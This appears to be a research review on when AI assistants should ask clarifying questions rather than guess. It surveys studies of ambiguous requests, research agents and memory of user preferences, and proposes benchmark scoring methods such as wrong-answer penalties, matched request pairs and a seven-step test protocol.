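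All five models handled at least 90 percent of the easier cases correctly. In the ambiguous cases, 78 percent of replies answered directly, without hedging or asking for clarification. GPT-4o hedged in 35 percent of these cases and asked in 5 percent, while Qwen3-32B hedged in 41 percent and asked in 8 percent. When the user also requested simple language, the share of direct answers rose to 97 percent. This is worrying because people who need simple language may be less able to spot a wrong assumption. All five models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

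When a name in a question could mean either a helicopter or an owl, the best reply is often to cover both, since the user can skip the half they don't need. An assistant can't do the same with actions. If the user asks it to text Sam and has two contacts called Sam, texting both would send at least one message to the wrong person.

Ellinger and Groh suggest that training is part of the cause. People who rate replies during training usually see one exchange at a time, so they don't see how a question helps later, and they tend to favour long answers that cover everything. Different training can reverse the habit. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in their test, on 1,388 pairs of better and worse replies, all about things that can fly. Its score on other ambiguous questions, such as "Why is it sweet?", rose from 13 to 96 percent, and it asked for clarification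 60 percent of the time. But every question in this comparison had two possible answers, so the result doesn't show whether the trained model would also ask when only one thing fitted.

### Research agents that answer a different question

The longer an assistant works before it reports back, the more time a wrong assumption can waste. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this with deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They began with the records of three junior researchers who had used such an agent for two weeks. In 176 cases, a researcher had to add information to a query before getting a satisfactory report. The original query lacked a limit such as a place or period in 45 percent of cases, a precise technical term in 37 percent and a preference about the answer in 33 percent.

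Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing tests and gave the agents both the original and the edited versions. The table shows the results on one test, ResearchQA, when they removed all such details from a query. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a report met the needs in the original query.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing | Score with the complete query | Score with the vague query |
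|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18% | 8% | 74% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 13% | 87% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1% | 6% | 93% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Citation accuracy did not drop significantly, so a user would have had little warning. One query was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to manage bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Other omissions did no harm. When a query about methotrexate for eczema left out that the eczema was moderate to severe, the report covered those cases anyway and kept its perfect score. An agent that asked about every missing detail would have wasted that user's time.

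In three of the four kinds of vague query, reports that stated an assumption lost more points than reports whose agent noticed no gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed only the worst gaps and could handle the milder ones by guessing. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can see it and object. When a report takes many searches to produce, though, the agent needs to state its assumption before it starts, because by the time the user reads it on the first page, the work is already done.

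GPT-5.4 asked the user in 13 to 18 percent of the vaguest queries across the three tests, while the other two agents asked in no more than 2 percent on any test. Wen and colleagues want agents to learn to distinguish missing information they can find by searching more from information only the user can supply. When queries were vague, these agents instead searched more widely, and in most cases more of their search terms came from neither the user nor the documents they had found.

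### Training a model to ask better questions

M R and colleagues trained an assistant, based on the small open model Qwen3-8B, to find out what only the user knows. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. A second model played the user. It had the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant earned a reward for each hidden detail that appeared in its final description.

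When each model could ask one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78 percent of the details and the original model recovered 28 percent. When the models could not ask questions, both recovered about 14 percent, so the training had improved the model's questions but not its guesses.

The researchers then tested both versions with 76 people in 456 rounds. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The photograph stayed in view and the first requests were long, typically 74 words, but people still left out details that mattered.

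| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained model, people answered fewer questions and got better pictures, but they read and wrote more because its questions were longer and led to longer answers. So counting questions is a poor way to measure how much an assistant bothers its user. The time saved is better evidence, though M R and colleagues didn't measure how tiring people found either version.

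In this study the assistant kept asking until the person stopped it, so the results show that a model can learn what to ask, which is a separate skill from knowing when to ask. In tests with simulated users, trained models that decided for themselves when to stop asking did so too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. They had never practised this decision, because every training session used a fixed number of questions unless the simulated user lost patience first. The task was also unusually tidy because participants had an exact target in front of them, whereas someone planning a holiday may not know the answers until they hear the questions.

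### Remembering how a user wants to be consulted

Users differ in how much they want an assistant to check with them, and the same user's preference may vary by situation. Someone may be happy for it to reschedule work meetings without asking but insist on approving every message to their family. By stating these preferences, the user tells the assistant how large *q* and *L* are in the threshold.

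Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants learn such preferences in *Why Bother Me Again?* They built four simulated users from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, changing the names so that models couldn't rely on their knowledge of the shows. Each user had 14 preferences, such as how far the assistant should act alone and how it should ask for missing information, with separate settings for work and personal life. The users never stated these settings but only reacted to what the assistant did, in 99 sessions over four months. Five events per user changed a preference, for example after an action by the assistant had an unwelcome result.

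The researchers then checked whether the assistant chose the setting the user wanted. Picking at random would have been right 45.2 percent of the time. Averaged over four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, assistants without memory were right 49.6 percent of the time. Three memory systems that search for relevant notes did no better, at about 50 percent. The best system kept its notes in a single file that the assistant read in full, and it reached 59.2 percent. When the researchers told the assistants the right setting, they chose it at least 96 percent of the time, so their difficulty was in learning and finding the preference.

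The search-based systems often failed because a preference about being consulted has little to do with the topic at hand. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent without being asked, and all three systems had stored the objection. When the assistant later had to decide whether to contact the user again, one search returned the old reminder without the objection and the other two returned unrelated events, so the assistant contacted the user. When it had the file instead, it saw the objection and did not contact the user.

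One user wanted to handle one task at a time in personal matters, but the file recorded this as a general rule, so the assistant applied it at work too. Across all the preferences that differed between work and personal life, the assistant got both settings right in 14 percent of cases with the file and 22 percent with no memory. A note such as "doesn't want to be asked" needs a scope, as a standing arrangement does. Otherwise, when a user tires of questions about lunch, the assistant may also stop asking about bank transfers.

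Even a correct setting didn't always change what the assistant did. Some users wanted it to gather missing information through a series of questions or in a structured way. When assistants with the correct setting still fell short, they had mostly asked too few questions and made assumptions instead. The users were all simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to real people, but Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in research agents.

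### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Developers also publish guidance on when their models should ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. It lists misunderstanding a task among the main risks, giving the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. It says the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. The model should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Both recommendations fit the threshold, which rises with the harm a mistake would do.

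The spec also says that when a model can't tell whether the user is following up or changing the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier conversation as relevant if that is plausible, taking into account how much time has passed. If the user has been discussing lunch with Sam Ortiz, the model should lean towards reading "Sam" in the next message as him, but less strongly if that message comes a week later.

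OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles for agents that the company added to its Model Spec in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer actions that it can undo, and tell the user about those it can't. The latest update to the spec, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. "Order the usual" has such a premise if the user has no usual order. The notes on updates since September 2025 mention no change to the advice on asking.

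An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it as a guideline, the level of instruction that is easiest to override. OpenAI says that context or a user's history can override a guideline without an explicit instruction. The model can therefore ask fewer questions of a user who dislikes them, but it then relies more on its memory of that user, and experiments by Li and colleagues show how unreliable such a memory can be.

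None of this guidance gives a numerical threshold for when to act or ask. The phrase "when appropriate" leaves the model to estimate both how likely it is to have understood the user and how much harm a mistake would do. A developer who builds an assistant on the model can decide some cases in advance, for instance by requiring approval for every message to a new recipient.

### Needless questions and silent assumptions

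People delegate a task so they can stop thinking about it, and every question gives part of the work back. Questions cause the most delay when the user isn't there to answer. An agent that stops at midnight to ask which hotel the user prefers may have done nothing more by morning. Asking for something the user has already said, or that the assistant could have looked up, also makes the assistant seem inattentive. Companies have noticed that users want fewer interruptions, and OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 in March 2026 as needing "less back and forth".

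Silent assumptions are risky because the user may never notice when one is wrong, as when a well-cited report covers the wrong kind of bleeding. Questions are an obvious nuisance, so users complain about them more reliably than about bad guesses. A developer who relies on complaints will end up with an assistant that guesses too much.

A shopping assistant that doesn't ask may also leave the choice to whoever designed the shop's page. M R and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models chose between products with matching prices and ratings. Many of the models were easily swayed by how the options were presented, but much less so when they had an explicit profile of what the user wanted. M R and colleagues add that a question can help people work out what they want, which matters more for writing a birthday speech than for booking a taxi.

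The case for asking is weakest when the assistant could find the answer itself or easily undo a mistake, and strongest when only the user knows the answer and the action is final. Many tasks contain both kinds of step, and an assistant can treat them differently. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it let the model show its plan at the start so that users could redirect it while it worked. Similarly, an agent arranging a trip overnight could book the train that the user named, reserve a room with free cancellation at the likelier hotel, and leave one question for the user to answer in the morning.

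## How to test inference without rewarding guesses

An agent that leaves the choice of hotel until morning would lose marks on most tests of language models because it has not finished the task, while one that guessed the hotel would sometimes be right. Developers use these scores to train and choose models, so tests that reward guessing encourage them to build assistants that guess.

### Why accuracy favours guessing

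*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a student's best answer has probability *p* of being right, writing it down earns *p* points on average and leaving a blank earns none, so guessing is the better choice however unsure the student is. A model that always guesses will likewise outscore an equally knowledgeable model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

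Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their main concern is false statements of fact, but an accuracy metric also gives a clarification question the same score as a blank answer. Suppose a test contains 100 requests to text Sam. In 50 of them, the user's history settles which Sam they mean. Each of the other 50 repeats one of these word for word, but the user's history leaves two Sams equally likely. Three assistants take the test, and all three find the right Sam whenever the history settles it.

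The assistant that always guesses gets all 50 settled requests right and about half of the 50 open ones, for an accuracy of about 75 percent. The one that always asks scores 0. The one that asks only when it needs to scores 50 percent, so the most useful of the three scores lower than the one that always guesses.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence level that the test states in its instructions. Answering is then worthwhile when its average score is above zero:

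*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75, and 9 points when it is 0.9. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

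With *t* at 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points. The assistant that always guesses now gets 75 points for its right answers and loses 100 for its 25 wrong ones, for a total of −25. The one that always asks gets 0, and the one that asks only when needed gets 50.

This rule has the same form as the threshold for deciding whether to ask, 1 − *q*/*L*, where *q* is the burden of a question and *L* the harm from a wrong action. Setting *t* equal to that threshold makes the penalty *L*/*q* − 1. With *q* at 1, the penalty would be 19 points for sending a text to the wrong Sam (*L* = 20) and 1 point for opening a draft to the wrong Sam (*L* = 2).

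Kalai and colleagues doubt that test designers can match penalties to real harms, because those harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even an arbitrary one, because developers might never agree on an unstated one. Matching penalties to harms is easier in tests of assistants than in tests of general factual questions, because designers can at least distinguish a draft from a sent message, or a refundable booking from a non-refundable one.

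A clarification question also differs from "I don't know" because the user can answer it, after which the assistant can finish the task. Suppose a test gives 1 point for the right action, takes off *c* points if the assistant had to ask first, and takes off *k* points for a wrong action. Acting without asking then earns more when:

*p* > 1 − *c*/(1 + *k*)

If *c* is 1, a question earns nothing and the rule is the same as the one for "I don't know". If *c* is 0.25, a question earns 0.75 points, and if a wrong action loses 4 points, the threshold is 0.95, as it was for texting Sam. On the 100 requests, always guessing still scores −25 and asking only when needed scores 87.5. Always asking scores 75, which seems high for an assistant that asks even when it doesn't need to.

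### Scoring matched requests together

A test can catch both guessing and needless questions by scoring requests in matched pairs, as the October 2026 grounding study did. In each pair, the history makes clear what one request refers to but leaves the other open. The assistant earns credit only if it acts correctly on the first and asks about the second. A lucky guess on the open request earns nothing, because the assistant had no good reason for it.

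| Scoring rule | Always guess | Always ask | Ask only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with no credit for asking | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 points off for a wrong action, 0 for asking | −25 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 points off for a wrong action, a quarter off for asking | −25 | 75 | 87.5 |
| Pairs handled correctly, out of 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

An assistant can also get some pairs right by chance. If it tossed a coin to decide whether to ask, it would handle a quarter of the pairs correctly, provided it could find the right Sam when it acted. If it asked 90 percent of the time, regardless of the history, it would handle 9 percent correctly. Low paired scores are therefore no evidence that an assistant can tell the two cases apart, and chance could produce the 3 to 23 percent that unaided assistants scored in the grounding study. Testers should also report how often the assistant asked in each half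 of the pairs, since equal rates would show that it ignored the difference.

Adding a third version of each request makes an assistant less likely to pass by guessing. In one history the user means Sam Ortiz, in another Sam Patel, and in the third it could be either, so the assistant should ask. An assistant that always prefers the more frequent contact will fail one of the first two. One that decides at random whether to ask, and picks a Sam at random when it doesn't, has at most a 1 in 27 chance of getting all three right.

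The versions should differ only in evidence that bears on the answer. If the open histories are always longer, or always mention both Sams while the settled ones mention one, a model can learn when to ask without working out what anyone meant. Both histories could mention both men. The settled one could place the lunch with Sam Ortiz today and the plumber's visit next week, while the open one could place both appointments at the same hour.

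### Who can say what the user meant

Such a test depends on someone knowing which Sam the user meant. Test designers often leave this to annotators, who read the conversation and choose an answer. Like someone listening to two strangers talk, annotators usually don't know what the speakers already know about each other.

*Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006) describes an experiment on such listeners by Schober and Clark (1989). One person described tangram figures to a partner while an overhearer, who had the same figures, heard everything but couldn't speak. The partners arranged their figures more accurately than the overhearers did. Overhearers did better if they had listened from the start than if they joined after the pair had settled on names. Letting overhearers stop and restart a recording didn't seem to help, so lack of time probably wasn't their main problem.

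More likely, the speaker kept going until the partner understood, and then moved on. An overhearer who was still confused couldn't ask for more. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) count the result among several confirmed predictions of the theory that partners work out references together.

In Catchpole's own experiments, partners chose from 24 figures and could talk freely. They identified 81 percent of the figures described to them, while overhearers, who listened to recordings, identified 63 percent. The difference was statistically significant when Catchpole compared figures but fell just short of significance when she compared people. It could also have arisen because the overhearers heard descriptions in a random order and from several speakers, or because the partners tried harder. The result agrees with Schober and Clark's but would be weak evidence on its own.

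Annotators are overhearers, so they should see both sides of a conversation. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* recounts an experiment by Fox Tree in which overhearers identified figures better from a conversation than from one person's description. A follow-up suggested that hearing more than one way to see each figure helped them. Catchpole found the same advantage in two experiments (64 and 66 percent for conversations, against 46 and 51 percent for monologues) but not in a third. Annotators should also see what the user said afterwards, because a later "No, my brother" is excellent evidence of whom the user meant by "Sam". The test must hide that correction from the assistant.

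Even so, an annotator usually knows less than the overhearers in these experiments, who could at least see the figures. The annotator may never have seen the user's calendar and has no memory of the lunch. Agreement between annotators doesn't solve this, because five people in Brighton may all take "next Friday" to mean the nearest one when a user from Glasgow meant the one after.

#### Two labels for each request

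Writing a script avoids this problem because the writer can decide that the user means Sam Ortiz before choosing any words. Asking real users also avoids it, but creates other problems.

| Who supplies the answer | What they know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside annotators | The conversation and any records the user shares | They may agree on something the user never meant |
| Scripted users | The intended meaning, which the writer fixed in advance | They may speak more neatly than real users, or leave out different things |
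| The users themselves | What they had in mind, if they had decided | They may forget, or accept a plausible result |

Researchers would do better to ask real users what they meant immediately after the request, before the assistant replies, because someone who has just seen "Texting Sam Ortiz" may agree without much thought. The user could choose from a list that includes "someone else" and "I hadn't decided". The last option matters for requests such as "Order the usual", where the user may simply expect something suitable. Researchers could ask about only a small random share of requests, because people who keep having to explain which Sam they mean will soon start typing surnames.

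But knowing what the user meant doesn't show what the assistant should have done. A user may have meant Sam Ortiz when nothing in the records favoured him over Sam Patel. The assistant should then ask, and if it guesses Sam Ortiz, it is right only by luck. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They suggest extending the theory to cover "hidden context" that the model can't see but a judge can use.

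A test of reference needs two labels for each request, one for what the user meant and one for whether the assistant had enough evidence to work it out. Only the user or the scriptwriter can reliably supply the first. Annotators can judge the second well if they see exactly the records the assistant could search, because they then have no private knowledge to sway them. If ten annotators independently split six to four between two people named Sam, the request is ambiguous, whatever the user meant. If all ten choose the same wrong Sam, the records were misleading, and the test should count that mistake by the assistant separately from careless ones.

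### What existing tests accept as right

Many tests have one right answer for each item. This makes grading simple and suits requests whose meaning is clear from the records, as in SPIEval, which told models to search instead of asking. But these tests can't distinguish a good inference from a lucky guess, and they give no credit for noticing that a request has two possible meanings.

Other tests accept any valid reading. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, March 2026) introduced 15,000 questions about dates and times in five languages. GPT-4o grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a date is ambiguous, the answer key lists every valid interpretation, and GPT-4o must accept any of them.

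That is reasonable for studying whether a model can calculate with dates, as Bhatia and colleagues did. But in a test of an assistant, it would reward guessing even more than ordinary accuracy does. On the 100 requests to text Sam, accepting either Sam in the open cases would give the guesser a perfect score. The assistant that asked only when needed would get 50, because the grader has no category for a clarification question. The nearest is "not attempted", which covers refusals, guesses and irrelevant replies.

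The grader can also make mistakes. In a check of 250 replies, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human graders 87 percent of the time. Errors at that rate could easily hide a small difference between two assistants.

A test can instead require the model to list all valid readings, as CivilTime-Bench does for a clock time that occurs twice. This shows whether the model noticed the ambiguity before it decides what to do. It also distinguishes an assistant that never found the plumber from one that found him and wrongly ruled him out. The score has to penalise extra candidates, or a model could succeed by listing every Sam in the address book. A complete list doesn't show whether the assistant would ask the user, since it might list both names and then text the first.

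#### Simulated users who answer questions

To see what happens after a question, many researchers have a second model play the user. This is cheap and repeatable, but the simulated user may be too cooperative. It always answers exactly what the assistant asked and never gets annoyed, whereas real people may stop answering, as they did with the picture-making assistant of M R and colleagues.

Two models may communicate unusually well with each other, as two copies of GPT-5 did in the tangram games of Jones and colleagues. A simulated user from the same model family as the assistant could make vague questions look clear, so a test should simulate users with several different models and compare their answers with those of real people.

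The simulated user should also have the limits of the person it represents. Someone who knows their plumber only as "Sam the plumber" can't answer a question about his surname. Some simulated users should take an hour to reply, and some should answer "yes" to "Your brother or Sam Ortiz?" Otherwise, an assistant that works only with ideal users will get a misleadingly high score.

### A puzzle with a known solution

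Another way to avoid disputes about meaning is to give two partners a task whose result anyone can check. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner, the helper, saw a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had 24 similar-looking pieces and had to reproduce the pattern from the helper's typed instructions. Half the people played the helper and half the worker. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four more that reused the same pieces in new arrangements.

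In half the pairs, the helper could see pictures of the worker's progress. These pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly than pairs that had only words. Accuracy didn't improve over the four puzzles in either group, although the repeated pieces gave partners a chance to learn from each other.

Poelitz and colleagues also counted words, messages, and how often the partners asked for clarification or repaired a misunderstanding. All of these counts were lower in pairs without the shared view, even though those pairs made more mistakes. The researchers had expected the counts to be higher, as they are when people work with each other. In one exchange, the person asked "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece, when it could have asked for a description.

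These results show that a conversation can get shorter without being successful. When GPT-4.1 was the helper and couldn't see the board, it used fewer words as the puzzles went on. This would have looked like growing efficiency if the researchers hadn't also checked the finished patterns. They attributed the drop to the model's failure to clarify and repair misunderstandings.

Comparing the result with the target shows whether the pair built the right pattern, but not what each phrase meant. A worker could misunderstand "the striped one" and still pick the right piece by luck. Poelitz and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the messages, but it had only the transcript, so it was an overhearer itself. The study also tested only one model, which is now old, so its scores matter less than its method of checking the result, the effort and the repairs together.

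### Confidence that responds to the stakes

A test that states its penalties can also check whether an assistant responds to them. Kalai and colleagues call this ability "behavioral calibration". The assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold, though it doesn't have to state a probability. Researchers can test this by asking it the same questions with different thresholds. At 0.8, no more than about one in five of its answers should be wrong. At 0.95, no more than one in twenty should be, and it should decline more often.

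Models don't necessarily learn when to answer and when to abstain from training that penalises mistakes. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), many earlier methods taught a model one fixed attitude to risk, so it couldn't adapt to users with different requirements. An earlier attempt trained models on thresholds stated in the prompt, but they didn't behave distinctly at different thresholds. The paper presents a method intended to teach models to make this adjustment.

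Another approach trains a model to give a confidence score with its answer and leaves an outside rule to determine whether to use that answer. The paper treats this extra step as a drawback, but it may suit an assistant because the surrounding software can apply different thresholds to opening a draft and sending a message.

But an assistant can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a settled request from an open one. Suppose it reports 75 percent confidence in its choice of Sam on every one of the 100 requests, and is right 75 times. With a threshold of 0.8 it would ask every time, and with a threshold of 0.7 it would never ask. Matched pairs would reveal the problem, because the assistant would treat both requests in every pair alike.

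People seldom give an assistant a numerical confidence threshold, so a test should also convey the stakes through the request. An assistant isn't ready to send medical results if it is careful with them only when told to "be 95 percent sure". Running each request with and without a stated threshold would show whether the assistant fails because it estimates its confidence poorly or because it misjudges the harm.

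### A protocol

A practical test could combine these methods in seven steps.

1. **Write the requests in families of three.** The words stay the same, while the history points to one referent, to another or to neither. Two hundred families, divided between names, dates, habits and standing arrangements, would make 600 requests. A score near 50 percent would then be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.
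2. **Label each request twice.** The scriptwriter records what the user means. Several annotators, who see only what the assistant can search, then judge whether the evidence settles it. The researchers rewrite or drop any family that doesn't work as intended.
3. **Let the assistant act.** It gets a copy of a phone or mailbox in which it can search, open drafts, send messages and make bookings, so the test can check what it did as well as what it said. It may also ask questions, and a simulated user with realistic limits replies.
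4. **Vary the harm.** Each family appears once with an action that is easy to undo, such as opening a draft, and once with one that isn't, such as sending the message. A good assistant should ask more often in the second case.
5. **Return to the same user later.** In a second session, the user makes a similar request. If the user has already answered the question and the answer still applies, asking it again counts as needless. If circumstances have changed, acting on the old answer counts as a mistake.
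6. **Compare simple strategies.** The researchers also score an assistant that always guesses, one that always asks, one that asks at random and one without access to the history. If the last of these does well, the test isn't measuring common ground.
7. **Check a sample with real people.** A few dozen volunteers use the assistant with their own contacts and calendars, in a version that can't contact anyone. They say what they meant before they see its reply. This shows whether the scripted requests resemble real ones.

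For each request, the researchers record whether the assistant acted correctly, whether it asked a question, and whether it needed to ask. A question is needless if the assistant already had enough evidence for that action or could have found the answer by searching. A wrong action counts as a mistake even if the user never notices it. The researchers should identify mistakes from the log of the assistant's actions, because the puzzle study shows that people may make few repairs when they can't see what has gone wrong.

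They also measure the user's effort until the task is finished correctly. This includes the time spent reading and answering questions, and the words the user has to type. After a mistake, it includes the time taken to notice it, explain what was wrong, undo the action and apologise to the wrong Sam. If answering a question takes 5 seconds on average and repairing a wrong message takes 100, a mistake is at least 20 times as bad as a question. It may be much worse, since time doesn't measure lost privacy or harm to other people.

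Testers should report separate counts before combining them into a score. Suppose two assistants try the same 50 pairs of requests to text Sam, where the history settles which Sam is meant in one request of each pair and leaves it open in the other. Assistant A asks about all 50 open requests, but also about 30 of the settled ones. Assistant B asks about none of the settled requests, but it asks about only 30 of the open ones and guesses on the other 20, getting 10 wrong.

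| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed questions | 50 | 30 |
| Needless questions | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong actions | 0 | 10 |
| Pairs handled correctly, out of 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Total cost if a question costs 1 and a wrong action costs 20 | 80 | 230 |
| Total cost if a question costs 1 and a wrong action costs 2 | 80 | 50 |

Assistant B handles more pairs correctly and is the better choice for opening drafts. Assistant A takes fewer wrong actions and is the better choice for sending messages, even though it asks 30 needless questions. A developer who saw only one of these two scores would choose the same assistant for both jobs. The separate counts let the developer choose an assistant for each job, and also show that A needs to search the history better and B needs to ask more often.
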